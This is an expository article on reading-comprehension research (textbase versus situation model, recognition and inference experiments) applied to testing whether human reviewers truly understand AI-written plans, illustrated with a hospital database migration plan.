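# Comprehension tests that tell memory of a plan from a working understanding of it

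## What a person can retain from reading a plan

Psychologists who study reading comprehension distinguish a reader's memory for a text from their understanding of the events it describes, because people can remember much of a text while understanding very little of those events. The difference matters when somebody has to approve a document before others act on it. An increasingly common example is a plan written by an AI system, which a human reviewer reads and then approves or rejects. In a comprehension test, the reviewer answers questions after reading the plan so that somebody else can judge whether they understood what they were approving.

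Approving a plan is poor evidence of understanding it. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) describes this problem in software. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand the code first, or the change won't work. A reviewer of an AI-written change that has already passed its automated tests has no such check, and can accept the change in the mistaken belief that they understand it.

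Asking reviewers whether they understood doesn't help much either. Spinellis points to the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand mechanisms, such as a sewing machine or a can opener, far more precisely than they do. Spinellis extends this to code by analogy and offers no measurements of reviewers. But Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, say that students also tend to misjudge how well they have understood their study material.

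Suppose, then, that a hospital has an AI system plan the move of its medication records from an old database to a new one. The plan has six steps:

1. Friday 22:00: stop entries in the old database and let wards use paper.
2. Copy all records to the new database.
3. Check that the record counts match.
4. Saturday 06:00: switch wards to the new database and enter the paper records.
5. For 48 hours, copy new entries back to the old database.
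6. Monday 06:00: delete the old database.

The plan doesn't state the purpose of step 5, though someone who has moved a database before will probably see it at once. As long as the old database keeps receiving the new entries, the wards can go back to it if the new one turns out to be faulty. Step 6 removes that option. A reviewer could recite both steps accurately without having noticed any of this.

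### Three levels of memory for a text

Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch's 1983 book *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* provides the standard vocabulary for what such a reviewer has and lacks. It distinguishes three levels at which readers represent a text.

Verbatim memory, which researchers usually call the surface level, is memory for the exact wording. It lets a reader say that step 1 contained "stop entries" and not "freeze entries".

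The textbase is memory for what the text states, whatever words it came in. Psychologists usually describe it as a network of propositions. A proposition is one unit of meaning, made of a predicate (an action, a property or a relation) and the things the predicate applies to, which are its arguments. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, write the idea that Nick goes to the movies as (GO-TO, NICK, MOVIES). In the same notation, step 5 of the hospital plan comes out roughly like this:

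```
P1  (COPY-TO, ENTRIES, DATABASE)
P2  (NEW, ENTRIES)
P3  (OLD, DATABASE)
P4  (LAST, P1, 48-HOURS)
```

One of P4's arguments is a whole proposition, P1, because it is the copying that lasts 48 hours. A reader who retains these four units remembers the content of step 5 even if they have forgotten the wording.

Propositions connect when they share an argument. Steps 5 and 6 are both about the old database, so they connect in a reader's textbase, but only as steps that concern the same object. The deletion also ends what the copying made possible, but the plan doesn't state this causal relation. A textbase can contain causal relations when the writer states them. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, parse two sentences from a text about the heart into nine propositions, two of which are "because". The hospital plan has no "because". Plans written as instructions often don't, and their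 readers have to supply the reasons.

A textbase also includes a text's main topics and how they are arranged. So a reviewer with only a good textbase could write a respectable summary: the hospital stops entries, copies, checks, switches over, copies back for two days and deletes.

The third level is the situation model, the reader's mental model of whatever the text describes. Gernsbacher, in *Activating Knowledge of Fictional Characters' Emotional States*, quotes van Dijk and Kintsch, who define it as representing "the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation, a text is about". Readers build it from the text and what they already know, and it can cover places, times, causes and people's goals. When the text is a plan, "working model" is a convenient name for it, because the reader needs a model of the plan in operation.

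Kintsch and Rawson's heart text shows how much of a situation model comes from outside the sentence being read. Its two sentences explain that blood can flow from the atria down into the ventricles through valves, which open in one direction like trapdoors. To make sense of this, a reader has to bring in the layout of the heart, which has two halves, each with an upper chamber above a lower one. Some readers already know the layout, and others have learned it from an earlier page. A reader who fails to bring it in may still form a correct textbase. According to Kintsch and Rawson, that reader could perhaps reproduce the text by rote, and could say that it was about valves, but could not draw correct inferences about how the heart functions.

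The three levels belong to a single representation in memory. Kintsch and colleagues say that Nick, in their example, is the same at every level. He is a word in a sentence, an argument in several propositions and the person who goes to the movies, and only his relations to everything else differ. A reviewer who has "only a textbase" is therefore a limiting case. Real reviewers have some mixture, and one reviewer may have a rich model of the switch on Saturday morning but only the stated facts about the copying back.

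Recognition experiments have shown that the levels also fade at different speeds. Wolfe and Bowdle use this to explain why students judge their own understanding more accurately some time after reading. The textbase fades faster than the situation model, so a delayed judgment has to rest more on the situation model. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who has just finished reading a plan is badly placed to judge how well they understand it, because they still remember its statements and can easily mistake that memory for understanding.

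### How readers build the levels

*The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (Kintsch, 1988) set out the construction-integration model, the best-known account of how a reader builds all this. During the construction phase, the reader forms propositions from the words and retrieves knowledge associated with them, largely regardless of whether it fits. During the integration phase, items that are well connected to the rest strengthen one another, and items with few or contradictory connections drop out. Kintsch and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about money lost when a masked gunman robbed a bank. The reader briefly constructs both meanings of "bank", but the river bank drops out because it has no links to the money or the gunman, usually without the reader noticing it.

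The second phase has a simple mathematical form. Kintsch and colleagues worked it through for a text of two sentences, in which Nick decides to go to the movies and looks at the newspaper to see what is playing. They divided the text into 38 elements (words and phrases, propositions, and parts of the situation) and put the strength of the connection between every pair into a matrix $C$. Each element started with an activation of 1/38. They then multiplied the list of activations $a$ by the matrix again and again, rescaling each time so that the total stayed at 1:

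$$a_{n+1} = \frac{C a_n}{\text{sum of the entries of } C a_n}$$

After seven rounds the values had practically stopped changing. Words and phrases ended up with the least activation, and elements of the situation model with the most. The general idea of a trip to the movies, which the researchers had added as a heading from common knowledge about such outings, was among the most active. This result is partly due to how the researchers set up the model. They found the connection strengths by trial and error, looking for a good fit to memory data, and they let situation elements connect across three steps while words and propositions reached only their immediate neighbours. The calculation shows that the account can be made precise, but it is much weaker evidence that readers' minds work this way.

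An engineer who reads that new entries will go back to the old database retrieves, among other things, the idea of keeping a way to return to it. That idea survives integration because it connects to the switch in step 4 and the deletion in step 6. A reviewer who has never heard of this practice doesn't retrieve the idea, and integration can't add it because it only strengthens ideas that are already present.

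This reviewer may well miss the gap. Kintsch (2005), in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*, holds that fluent adult reading is more like perception than deliberate analysis, and that readers turn to problem solving only when normal comprehension breaks down. The plan's six steps are short, in chronological order, and all about the same two databases, so the reviewer's comprehension is unlikely to break down.

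Prior knowledge can also mislead a reader. Kintsch adds that once readers have settled on a familiar pattern (a schema), they tend, at least at first, to interpret ambiguous material to fit it. For example, a reviewer who has decided that the plan describes a routine backup could easily read step 5 as making a spare copy for the archive. This reviewer has a coherent working model of the plan, but it's wrong. A test therefore has to check whether the reviewer's model is correct as well as whether there is one.

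### Remembering a text and learning from it

In a 1994 article, *Text Comprehension, Memory, and Learning*, Kintsch used the levels to distinguish remembering a text from learning from it. A reader who remembers a text can reproduce it in some form, whether by reciting it, recognising its sentences, paraphrasing it or summarising it. A reader who has learned from it can use its information in other ways, for instance to solve a problem that isn't in the text. A decent textbase is enough for remembering, but learning takes a situation model that the reader has connected to what they already knew. Kintsch and Rawson write that without this connection, what the reader took from the text remains "inert knowledge at best".

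*From comprehension to learning and back again*, a commentary on this part of Kintsch's work, interprets Kintsch as saying that learning from a text requires deep comprehension that goes beyond a basic situation model, and that getting there takes effort and often intention. In the hospital plan, most adults can picture the weekend: nurses write on paper through Friday night, and on Saturday morning they sit down at a new screen. That picture is a basic situation model. A reviewer can have it without doing the further work of figuring out what each database contains at noon on Sunday, and whether the wards could go back to the old one at that point. Those answers bear on whether the plan is safe.

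### What each level lets a reviewer say

A reviewer who remembered only the plan's exact wording could complete the phrase "for 48 hours, copy new entries…" and tell the original sentence from a reworded one. But if a colleague paraphrased it as "keep the old system up to date until Monday", the reviewer could not tell whether the meaning was the same.

A reviewer who has only a textbase can easily paraphrase the plan. They can say when the wards move to paper, what the staff compare before the switch, and how long the copying back lasts, and they can put the steps in order. But if they are asked why entries stop before the copying begins, they can only answer that this step comes first.

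A reviewer with a sound working model can answer that question. If the wards kept adding records during the copying, some might miss the copy, and step 3 would compare counts while the number of records was still changing. The reviewer can also explain that matching counts show only that the new database has the right number of records, because a record with a wrong dose still counts as one. They can see that the doses nurses give on Friday night are in neither database until somebody types in the paper records, so a nurse who looks only at the new screen at 06:15 on Saturday might give a patient a second dose. And they know that a serious fault found on Monday at 09:00 is a different kind of problem from the same fault found on Sunday.

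These answers all follow from the plan and some knowledge of databases and wards, though the plan states none of them. A reviewer who can't produce them might still get full marks on a quiz about times, durations and the order of the steps.

Kintsch and Rawson note that the usual kinds of test question differ in how much they rely on memory for the text, deeper understanding, or both. Wolfe and Bowdle suggest, as a rule of thumb, that essays and open-ended short answers are often better for assessing the situation model, and multiple-choice, true/false and fill-in-the-blank items for assessing the textbase. They allow for exceptions, and "How long does the copying back last?" would be one, because a reader can answer this open-ended question by remembering a single statement.

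It is safer to sort questions by what a reviewer needs to answer them. A recall question, such as "when do the wards go over to paper?", can be answered from a single statement in the plan. An inference question, such as "why copy new entries into a database that is due for deletion?", has an answer that the plan doesn't state. The reviewer can reach it only by combining statements, or a statement and some knowledge. A what-if question is about what would happen if one part of the plan changed or failed, for example if the new database broke down on Sunday afternoon. A transfer question is a task in which the reviewer has to apply what they read to a case the plan doesn't cover, for example by ordering the steps for a move of the hospital's laboratory results. An anomaly item is a contradiction, omission or error that the reviewer has to notice without a prompt. For example, a version of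 the plan might put the deletion on Sunday at 06:00, when the copying back is only half done.

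## How experiments separate memory for a text from a model of its situation

A correct answer about a text rarely comes from one level of memory alone. Suppose somebody asks a reviewer whether the hospital plan contained the sentence "For 48 hours, copy new entries back to the old database", and the reviewer says yes. They may remember the words, or only the content, or they may have forgotten both and be reasoning that a sensible plan would include such a step. In the 1980s psychologists began to separate these possibilities by comparing people's answers to pairs of sentences that differ at only one level.

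### One sentence in four versions

Schmalhofer and Glavanov (1986), in *Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual*, separated readers' memory for a text from their model of its situation. They used a technical text, which makes their work more relevant to plans than the many experiments that use stories. They wrote a 742-word introduction to data in the programming language LISP. It explained atoms, LISP's simplest data items, and the larger expressions built from them. The readers were University of Colorado undergraduates who knew no LISP.

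Half of the students expected to write a summary of the manual afterwards (the summary readers), and the other half expected to write LISP expressions and check whether given ones were correct (the programming readers). In the first experiment, 64 students read at their own pace while a computer timed each sentence. The summary readers took 407 seconds on average and the programming readers took 326. Summary readers spent the most time per word on the introduction, the outline and the closing summary, while programming readers spent the most on the paragraphs that introduced LISP's basic concepts.

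The second experiment tested what such readers retain. Another 64 students, with the same two goals, studied the manual for nine minutes each, so that neither group had more time. They then saw test sentences and had to judge whether each one had appeared in the manual word for word. Schmalhofer and Glavanov had taken 20 sentences from the manual and written three altered versions of each:

| Version | Example | Original wording? | Stated in the manual? | True of LISP? |
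|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PSY100 is a legal atom, that concludes with a number. | yes | yes | yes |
| Paraphrased | PSY100 is a legal atom, which ends with a numeral. | no | yes | yes |
| Meaning-changed | PSY100 is a legal atom, which begins with a letter. | no | no | yes |
| Correctness-changed | PSY.100 is a legal atom, that contains a dot. | no | no | no |

The last sentence is false because a LISP atom can't contain a dot. Each student judged five sentences of each kind and saw only one version of any original.

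The method depends on each row of the table differing from the next by a single "yes". An original and its paraphrase have the same content and are both true, so a student who accepts originals more often than paraphrases must remember some of the wording. A paraphrase and a meaning-changed sentence are both true and both reworded, but only the paraphrase repeats something from the manual, so a student who accepts paraphrases more often must have a textbase. Neither the meaning-changed sentence nor the correctness-changed one is in the manual, and only the meaning-changed one is true. A student who accepts "begins with a letter" more readily than "contains a dot" is using some idea of what LISP allows, which is part of the situation model.

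The method works only because people's memory for wording is poor. A student who remembered every word would accept the original sentences and reject all others, and those answers would reveal nothing about the other two levels. Real students are unsure of the wording, so they judge by whether the content seems familiar or whether the sentence fits what they now believe about LISP.

The comparison between meaning-changed and correctness-changed sentences has a flaw. To make a sentence false, Schmalhofer and Glavanov also altered the example in it, from PSY100 to PSY.100. A student who remembered how the example was spelled could reject the false sentence without knowing any rule about dots. The researchers chose alterations that are hard to notice, such as one added or missing dot, but the scores for wording can't rule out that students remembered the spelling, because the paraphrases left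 the examples unchanged. Some of what the researchers counted as understanding of LISP may therefore be memory for examples.

### Turning "yes" answers into d′

The obvious way to compare two kinds of sentence is to subtract one percentage of "yes" answers from the other. Schmalhofer and Glavanov used d′ instead, a measure of how well people tell two kinds of item apart, corrected for a general tendency to say yes:

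$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Within each pair, the hit rate is the proportion of "yes" answers to the sentence that has the feature being tested, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of "yes" answers to the sentence that lacks it. For the textbase, accepting a paraphrase is a hit, and accepting a sentence with a changed meaning is a false alarm. The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area below it, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

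Take an invented group of readers who say yes to 80% of originals, 70% of paraphrases, 50% of meaning-changed sentences and 20% of correctness-changed sentences:

- verbatim: z(0.80) − z(0.70) = 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32
- textbase: z(0.70) − z(0.50) = 0.52 − 0 = 0.52
- situation: z(0.50) − z(0.20) = 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84

A second group with equally good memories but a greater willingness to say yes might have rates of 0.91, 0.85, 0.69 and 0.37. This group accepts more sentences of every kind, including nearly twice as many false ones, and its gap between originals and paraphrases is six percentage points instead of ten. However, its three d′ values are all within 0.02 of the first group's.

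Kintsch and colleagues describe an experiment by Susan Zimny in which people judged whether they had seen particular sentences, either right after reading or up to four days later. People tested immediately were strict about claiming to have seen a sentence. After four days, people accepted much weaker evidence, and raw "yes" rates rose even as memory got worse.

The formula assumes that the strength of people's memory for each kind of sentence is normally distributed, with the same spread for both kinds. It also works poorly with small numbers. A reviewer who accepts all five originals has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Researchers can adjust for this, but d′ suits a group of readers or a long test much better than one reviewer and a short quiz.

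### What the LISP readers retained

During the test a tone sounded every two seconds and students gave a fresh yes or no each time, so the researchers could follow a judgment as it settled. It took about five seconds. The settled answers in the second experiment looked like this:

| | Summary readers | Programming readers |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to originals | 0.726 | 0.760 |
| "Yes" to paraphrases | 0.732 | 0.636 |
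| "Yes" to meaning-changed sentences | 0.489 | 0.564 |
| "Yes" to correctness-changed sentences | 0.165 | 0.161 |
| d′, verbatim | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| d′, textbase | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| d′, situation | 1.15 | 1.42 |

(The d′ values are averages of the students' individual scores. Putting the group rates into the formula gives somewhat different numbers, for example 0.65 instead of 0.84 for the summary readers' textbase.)

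The summary readers could not tell the manual's own wording from a paraphrase at all, but they were fairly good at telling what the manual had stated from what was true but unstated. The programming readers were poor at the latter and did best at telling true sentences about LISP from false ones.

A single overall score would not have shown that the two groups differed in which level their answers came from. The three d′ values in each column add up to the total distance between originals and correctness-changed sentences, which is 1.89 for the summary readers and 2.05 for the programming readers. Schmalhofer and Glavanov found no reliable difference in overall performance. A single total for a reviewer's comprehension test could hide the same kind of difference.

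Both groups also accepted about half of the meaning-changed sentences. The students had just finished studying the manual and were asked only whether they had seen each exact sentence, yet they claimed to remember statements the manual didn't contain, apparently because the statements fitted what it described.

Contrary to prediction, the programming readers remembered the wording better than the summary readers. Schmalhofer and Glavanov suspected that the programming readers had studied the example sentences more closely and still had them in short-term memory. So they ran a third experiment, again with 64 students, who worked on an unrelated text for about 15 minutes between reading and test. Memory for wording was now too weak to detect in either group, and the textbase scores no longer differed reliably between the groups. For the situation model, curves fitted to the answers levelled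 off at a d′ of about 1.74 for programming readers and 1.20 for summary readers. When the researchers analysed both experiments together, the effect of the reading goal on the pattern of scores was only marginal (p < 0.1).

There is therefore stronger evidence that memory for a text is separate from a model of its situation than that a reader's goal shifts the balance between them. It would be rash to conclude that asking reviewers to summarise a plan harms their understanding of it. But the summary readers in the first experiment spent 25% longer on the manual, and nothing in the later experiments suggests that summary readers understand LISP better, so time spent on a plan is weak evidence that a reviewer has a working model of it.

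Zimny's experiment, with different texts and longer delays, also supports the separation. She wrote 18 short texts about familiar routines, such as going to the movies, and tested separate groups immediately, after 40 minutes, after two days and after four days. Memory for wording was detectable only on the immediate test. Memory for the textbase started strong and declined, but was still above zero after four days. Memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Kintsch and colleagues warn that these rates depend on the material and the task, and that in other settings people remember wording for a long time or forget situations. The familiar routines probably helped too, because anyone who has been to a cinema had most of the model before reading, which isn't true of a reviewer reading an unfamiliar design.

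Researchers also disagree about what the scores measure. Schmalhofer and Glavanov discuss a rival account in which readers store only propositions, with no separate situation model in memory, and work out whether a sentence is plausible when they are tested. They reply that if this account were right, the programming readers, who had concentrated on the details of LISP, should have had the better textbase for those details, but in the second experiment they had the worse one. That difference disappeared in the third experiment, which weakens the reply somewhat, and Schmalhofer and Glavanov say only that "some question remains".

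This dispute matters for testing reviewers mainly because of timing. A reviewer who works out the purpose of step 5 only when asked may give a perfect answer without having thought of it when they approved the plan.

The evidence conflicts on whether a quick answer shows which level a reader is using. Schmalhofer and Glavanov estimated that the situation model began to affect judgments after about 0.7 seconds and the textbase after about 1.8 seconds. Kintsch and colleagues compared people with different prior knowledge and found that novices judged quickly from wording and textbase, while experts took longer because they also consulted their situation model.

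Prior knowledge also made a large difference with the LISP manual. *Distinct Characteristics of Verbatim, Propositional and Situational Representations in Text Comprehension* (Schmalhofer, 1984) describes a fourth experiment, in which people with and without a programming background studied the manual. Everyone remembered what it meant, but only those with a programming background also gained general knowledge of LISP.

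### Recalling a town without knowing its layout

The LISP experiments used people's mistakes about what they had read as evidence of what they understood. Perrig and Kintsch (1985), in *Propositional and situational representations of text*, tested understanding more directly by asking readers to use what they had learned.

They described a fictitious town in two texts with the same information. One text gave the layout in geographic terms, as somebody would who was looking at a map. The other gave directions for driving through the town. Readers recalled the text they had read, and then judged whether statements about the town were true. Some statements came from the text, and others followed from it without appearing in it. (If a text places the church north of the square and the station north of the church, for example, then the station is north of the square, whether or not any sentence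 mentions it.)

In the first experiment, readers recalled the texts about the town quite well but were poor at inferring spatial relations that the texts had left unstated. This is the clearest case of good recall alongside a poor situation model, and it is the reason to distrust a reviewer's fluent account of a plan.

In their second experiment, Perrig and Kintsch used simpler texts, and this time readers did make the inferences. Ordinary readers can therefore make such judgments when the text lets them build a model, which partly answers the objection that any group would do worse at inference because it is harder than recall. Perrig and Kintsch concluded that free recall depends on a textbase, while inference requires a situation model, either a mental map or something closer to a procedure for getting around.

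Readers in the second experiment did best when the form of the question matched the form of the text they had read. The hospital plan resembles the driving directions because it describes the weekend step by step. The question "What do the wards do once the counts match?" follows the same order. The question "At noon on Sunday, which databases contain a dose that a nurse recorded at 11:00?" requires a view of the whole system at one moment, more like the map. If plans work the way descriptions of towns do, a reviewer could answer the first question and fail the second, or at least find it harder. A test that only follows the order of the steps would not reveal this difficulty.

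### When a clearer text helps

If a reviewer lacks a working model of a plan, the natural remedy is to make the plan more explicit. Whether this helps seems to depend on the reviewer and on how the tester measures the result.

McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) studied this in two experiments on science texts, reported in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* In the first, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, then recalled it, answered written questions and sorted key words into groups. Students did better with the versions that explained more and made the overall structure clear. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote four versions of a text, varying local and global coherence independently. Local coherence is how easily a reader can connect neighbouring sentences, and replacing a pronoun with the noun it refers to can raise it. Global coherence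 is how clearly the parts fit an overall theme, and headings raise it.

Students who knew little about the subject benefited from a coherent text, while those who knew a lot benefited from a minimally coherent one. McNamara and colleagues argue that knowledgeable readers of the minimally coherent text had to fill in the missing relations themselves, and that doing so improved their understanding.

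The pattern also depended on the measure. Free recall and questions about what the text stated mainly measured superficial understanding. Inference questions, problem-solving questions and the sorting task relied on the situation model, and the extra work helped mainly on these. A tester who had used only recall questions would have drawn a different conclusion about which text was better for the knowledgeable students.

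The finding that experts learn more from a less coherent text is well known but shaky. Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, reviewed the work of McNamara's group and found three different patterns on measures of the situation model. In some comparisons coherence made no difference. In others the less coherent text helped knowledgeable readers and made no difference to the rest. It helped knowledgeable readers and hurt the rest in only some comparisons. More recently, *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* tested 511 high school students with more and less cohesive versions of a reading assessment. Prior knowledge had a robust effect on their scores, and cohesion had no overall effect. Opposite effects could have cancelled out, so this result doesn't refute the 1996 finding, but it also gives no reason to expect a large benefit from rewriting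 a text.

None of this justifies vague plans. When a biology student fills a gap in a textbook, there is a right answer that the writer left out, but a gap in an AI's plan may mean that the plan has no such step. A knowledgeable reviewer who fills the gap from experience could approve a step that nobody is going to carry out.

A more explicit plan does change the test. Suppose the AI rewrites step 5 as "For 48 hours, copy new entries back to the old database, so that the wards can return to it if the new one fails." The plan is better for the reader, but "Why copy new entries back?" is now a recall question instead of an inference question. Question writers therefore have to check their questions against the final text of the plan, and again whenever the AI revises it.

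### What recall and paraphrase questions can show

A reviewer who scores well on recall questions has read the plan and retained its content. This is worth checking because people do approve documents they haven't read. But Perrig and Kintsch's readers retained what they had read and still couldn't use it.

A tester can't tell from a high recall score alone whether a reader has a working model of the plan or only a textbase, because a good situation model also improves recall. According to Long and colleagues, one of the earliest findings in the field was that readers with relevant knowledge both understand a text better and remember it better. An engineer who knows why step 5 comes before step 6 will easily recall both in the right order, but someone who doesn't know the reason can reach the same score by reading the plan three times.

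Readers can get the same score on a recognition test while relying on different kinds of memory. Long and colleagues describe an earlier study by Long and Prat, who had people read a *Star Trek* story and then pick out its sentences from among others. Readers who knew a lot about *Star Trek* recognised no more sentences overall than readers who knew little. But when the researchers asked what kind of memory lay behind each answer, the knowledgeable readers more often reported vividly recollecting the sentence, while the less knowledgeable readers more often reported that it just felt familiar.

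Free recall, in which people write down everything they remember, gives a tester more evidence than short questions do. In *The influence of situation models on the free recall of narrative texts*, readers who had built a situation model recalled more spatial information than readers who had concentrated on the text. They also produced more intrusions, which are details that came from their model and weren't in the text. The benefit to memory seemed to arise mostly during reading rather than recall.

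Intrusions are useful to anyone who marks a reviewer's account of a plan. Suppose a reviewer writes, "They keep the old system current for two days in case they have to go back." The plan doesn't mention going back, so those last words are the best evidence in the sentence that the reviewer has a working model, though a strict marker would ignore them or count them as an error. An intrusion can also reveal a wrong model, such as the one in which step 5 makes a spare copy for the archive. A marker should therefore note what reviewers add as well as what they leave out.

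Low recall is easier to interpret than high recall. If a reviewer can't say, ten minutes after reading, that the plan deletes the old database on Monday morning, they can't have a working model of when the hospital can no longer return to the old system. General knowledge about databases can't supply that fact. This inference holds only if the question concerns something the plan's operation depends on, since a reviewer can forget whether the wards switch at 06:00 or 06:30 and still understand the plan. The marker must also accept any wording, and the test must come soon after reading, because the textbase fades and a reviewer who has forgotten the details a few days later may have understood them at the time. If the reviewer has the plan open, recall questions test only whether they can find a sentence.

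Paraphrase questions ask whether a reworded statement matches the plan. They rule out reviewers who have only memorised phrases, but otherwise have the same limits as recall questions. Their quality depends heavily on the wrong options. The LISP students rejected more than 80% of the correctness-changed sentences, which they could do without remembering the manual because those sentences conflicted with what they had learned about LISP. Similarly, if the only wrong option in a quiz is "delete the new database on Saturday", a reviewer can reject it by common sense without having read the plan.

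The four versions carry over to step 5 quite easily:

- Original: For 48 hours, copy new entries back to the old database.
- Paraphrased: For two days, copy new entries back to the previous database.
- Meaning-changed: For 48 hours, keep the old database running.
- Correctness-changed: For 48 hours, keep the old database switched off.

The plan doesn't state that the old database keeps running, but the database must keep running to receive the copies. To reject this sentence as absent from the plan, a reviewer has to remember what the plan stated. The last two versions differ only in whether they are true of the plan, and neither reuses an altered detail that a reviewer could spot from memory, so they avoid the flaw in the LISP sentences.

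It would be odd, though, to count a real reviewer's "yes" to "keep the old database running" as a mistake, since the reviewer has understood something the plan left unsaid. Schmalhofer and Glavanov had to infer understanding from such errors because they asked only whether the sentence had appeared. A tester can ask both "Does the plan state this?" and "Would this be true if the hospital carried out the plan?", the second of which is already an inference question. A reviewer who answers no and then yes has distinguished what the plan says from what would follow from it.

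## Inference questions that connect the steps of a plan

A reviewer can tell from a single step of the hospital plan that the old database keeps running on Sunday. But much of what a reviewer needs to know, such as how long the hospital can still reverse its decision, follows only from several steps together. To write questions about such things, a tester has to know which connections a good working model contains.

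### What a working model has to connect

Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, reviewed fifteen years of research on situation models. They took from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird the idea that a situation model covers five dimensions at once: time, space, cause, intention, and the actors and objects involved. His example was a football game. Someone who understands the game knows what happened when and where, what led to what, and what the players were trying to do.

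All five dimensions apply to the hospital plan, although "space" here mostly means where a record is:

| Dimension | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | For how long do the wards rely on paper? | Eight hours, from Friday 22:00 to Saturday 06:00 |
| Space | At 02:00 on Saturday, where is the record of a dose given at midnight? | On paper only |
| Cause | What keeps the number of records from changing during step 3? | Nobody has entered anything since Friday 22:00 |
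| Intention | Why does the hospital keep the old database until Monday? | So that the wards can return to it |
| Actors | Who types in the paper records? | The plan doesn't say |

A reviewer who answers "the nurses" to the last question has filled in a detail the plan leaves open. They may be wrong, since the nurses could well be busy with patients at 06:00 on a Saturday.

Zwaan and Radvansky complained that nearly all experiments had measured one dimension at a time. Most measured space or causes and motives, and very few measured time. A tester therefore can't infer from that research whether a reader who has the timing right is likely to have the causes right too. It is safer to ask about every dimension that the plan's safety depends on.

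A numbered list can mislead a reader about when steps happen. Zwaan and Radvansky describe an experiment by Glenberg and Langston, who gave people texts about four-step procedures in which the two middle steps had to happen simultaneously, though a text can only describe them one after the other. When a picture showed the two steps side by side, readers connected both of them equally strongly to the first step and to the last, as the real procedure required. When the picture showed the steps in sequence, readers' memory followed the order of the text. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) report that some researchers believe mathematical proofs similarly hide their structure from students by presenting everything in a line.

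The hospital plan has an overlap of this kind at 06:30 on Saturday, when somebody is still typing in Friday night's paper records, the wards are already using the new database, and the copying back has begun. So "Which parts of the plan are under way at 06:30 on Saturday?" is a better question than "What comes after step 4?"

### Deriving questions from a dependency graph

A tester can find the connections systematically by drawing a dependency graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from one step to another that needs something from it. The hospital plan is small enough to write its graph as a list:

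```
1 → 2   nobody changes the records during the copying
1 → 3   the number of records stays still during the check
1 → 4   Friday night's paper records need typing in
2 → 3   there is a copy to compare with the original
2 → 4   the new database has the records that the wards need
3 → 4   matching counts clear the way for the switch
4 → 5   new entries start to arrive, and the 48 hours begin
5 → 6   the deletion waits until the copying back is over
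```

Each arrow between steps can become a question, such as "What does step 4 need from step 1?" Questions that follow a path along several arrows are harder.

Drawing the graph also tests the tester's own understanding of the plan. The plan requires staff to check the counts but doesn't make the switch depend on the result, so the text doesn't support the arrow from step 3 to step 4, even though it looks obvious. A tester who can't support an arrow from the text or from reliable knowledge should ask whoever is responsible for the plan about it before asking the reviewer.

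One question that uses a longer path is "Until when could wards return to the old database without losing entries, and why?" The answer is Monday at 06:00. The wards start using the new database on Saturday at 06:00 (step 4), and the hospital copies new entries back to the old one for the next 48 hours (step 5). During that time the old database has the same entries as the new one, apart from any still being copied. When the copying stops, the hospital deletes the old database (step 6).

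"Monday 06:00" also appears in step 6, so a reviewer who remembers only the deletion can give the right time and even add a true but incomplete reason, "because that's when they delete it". If the hospital kept the old database without updating it, wards that returned to it on Sunday would lose everything entered since Saturday morning. The marks should therefore go to the explanation, which has to mention the copying back. Another solution is to ask about a moment the plan doesn't mention, as in "At noon on Sunday, which of the weekend's entries does the old database contain?"

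Inference questions differ in what the reviewer has to add to the text, and they go wrong in different ways.

- A joining question needs only statements from the plan. To say how long the wards rely on paper, a reviewer takes the times in steps 1 and 4 and subtracts. With the plan open in front of them, they can do this without understanding anything about the move. Joining questions become more demanding when they need more statements, or statements that are far apart.
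- A knowledge question needs a fact from outside the plan as well. For example: "Step 2 has garbled one patient's dose. Where could staff find the right figure on Sunday?" The answer is the old database, because copying leaves the original as it was and step 5 adds only new entries. A careful reader who knows little about databases may fail this question, while an engineer might answer it from experience alone, which only a no-reading baseline would reveal.
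- A purpose question asks what a step is for when the plan doesn't say, as in "Why copy new entries into a database that is due for deletion?" People can invent a reason for almost any step. The word "why" also tells the reviewer that a reason exists, which they might not have suspected. A more neutral version asks the reviewer to write down the purpose of every step, or "can't tell".

### Knowing the operations without knowing the purpose

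Readers seem to grasp what a set of instructions does, and in what order, before they grasp what it is for. The best evidence comes from programmers. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, treated programs as texts and noted that the ordinary-language texts most like them are instructions for carrying out a task, which makes the work unusually relevant to plans.

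In the first study, 80 professional programmers read eight fragments of real programs, each 15 lines long. They studied each fragment for four and a half minutes in total and answered yes/no questions from memory. One fragment processed a list of clients and calculated the average size of their orders. The questions covered five kinds of information (the examples here are in plain English instead of variable names):

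| Kind of information | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Does the order total start at zero? | 15% |
| Control flow (what happens in what order) | Does the client count include the last record in the file? | 21% |
| Data flow (what affects what) | Does the number of clients affect the average for active clients? | 28% |
| State (what is true at a given moment) | Does the record number have a known value when this part ends? | 30% |
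| Function (what the program is for) | Will the program compute an average? | 34% |

Guessing every answer would produce 50% errors, so these professionals, who averaged about ten years' experience, were not very far above chance on function questions. COBOL programmers had particular trouble with these questions, while FORTRAN programmers did better on them than on questions about data flow or state. Pennington suspected that the COBOL programmers had not got as far in understanding the fragments in the time available.

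The second study was closer to real work. Forty of the same programmers, from the top and bottom quarters of the first study, spent 45 minutes on a 200-line program that kept track of the space for cables in a building. They then wrote a summary and answered 20 questions. Again they did best on control flow and worse on function and state. In their summaries, 57% of the statements described procedures and only 13% described functions.

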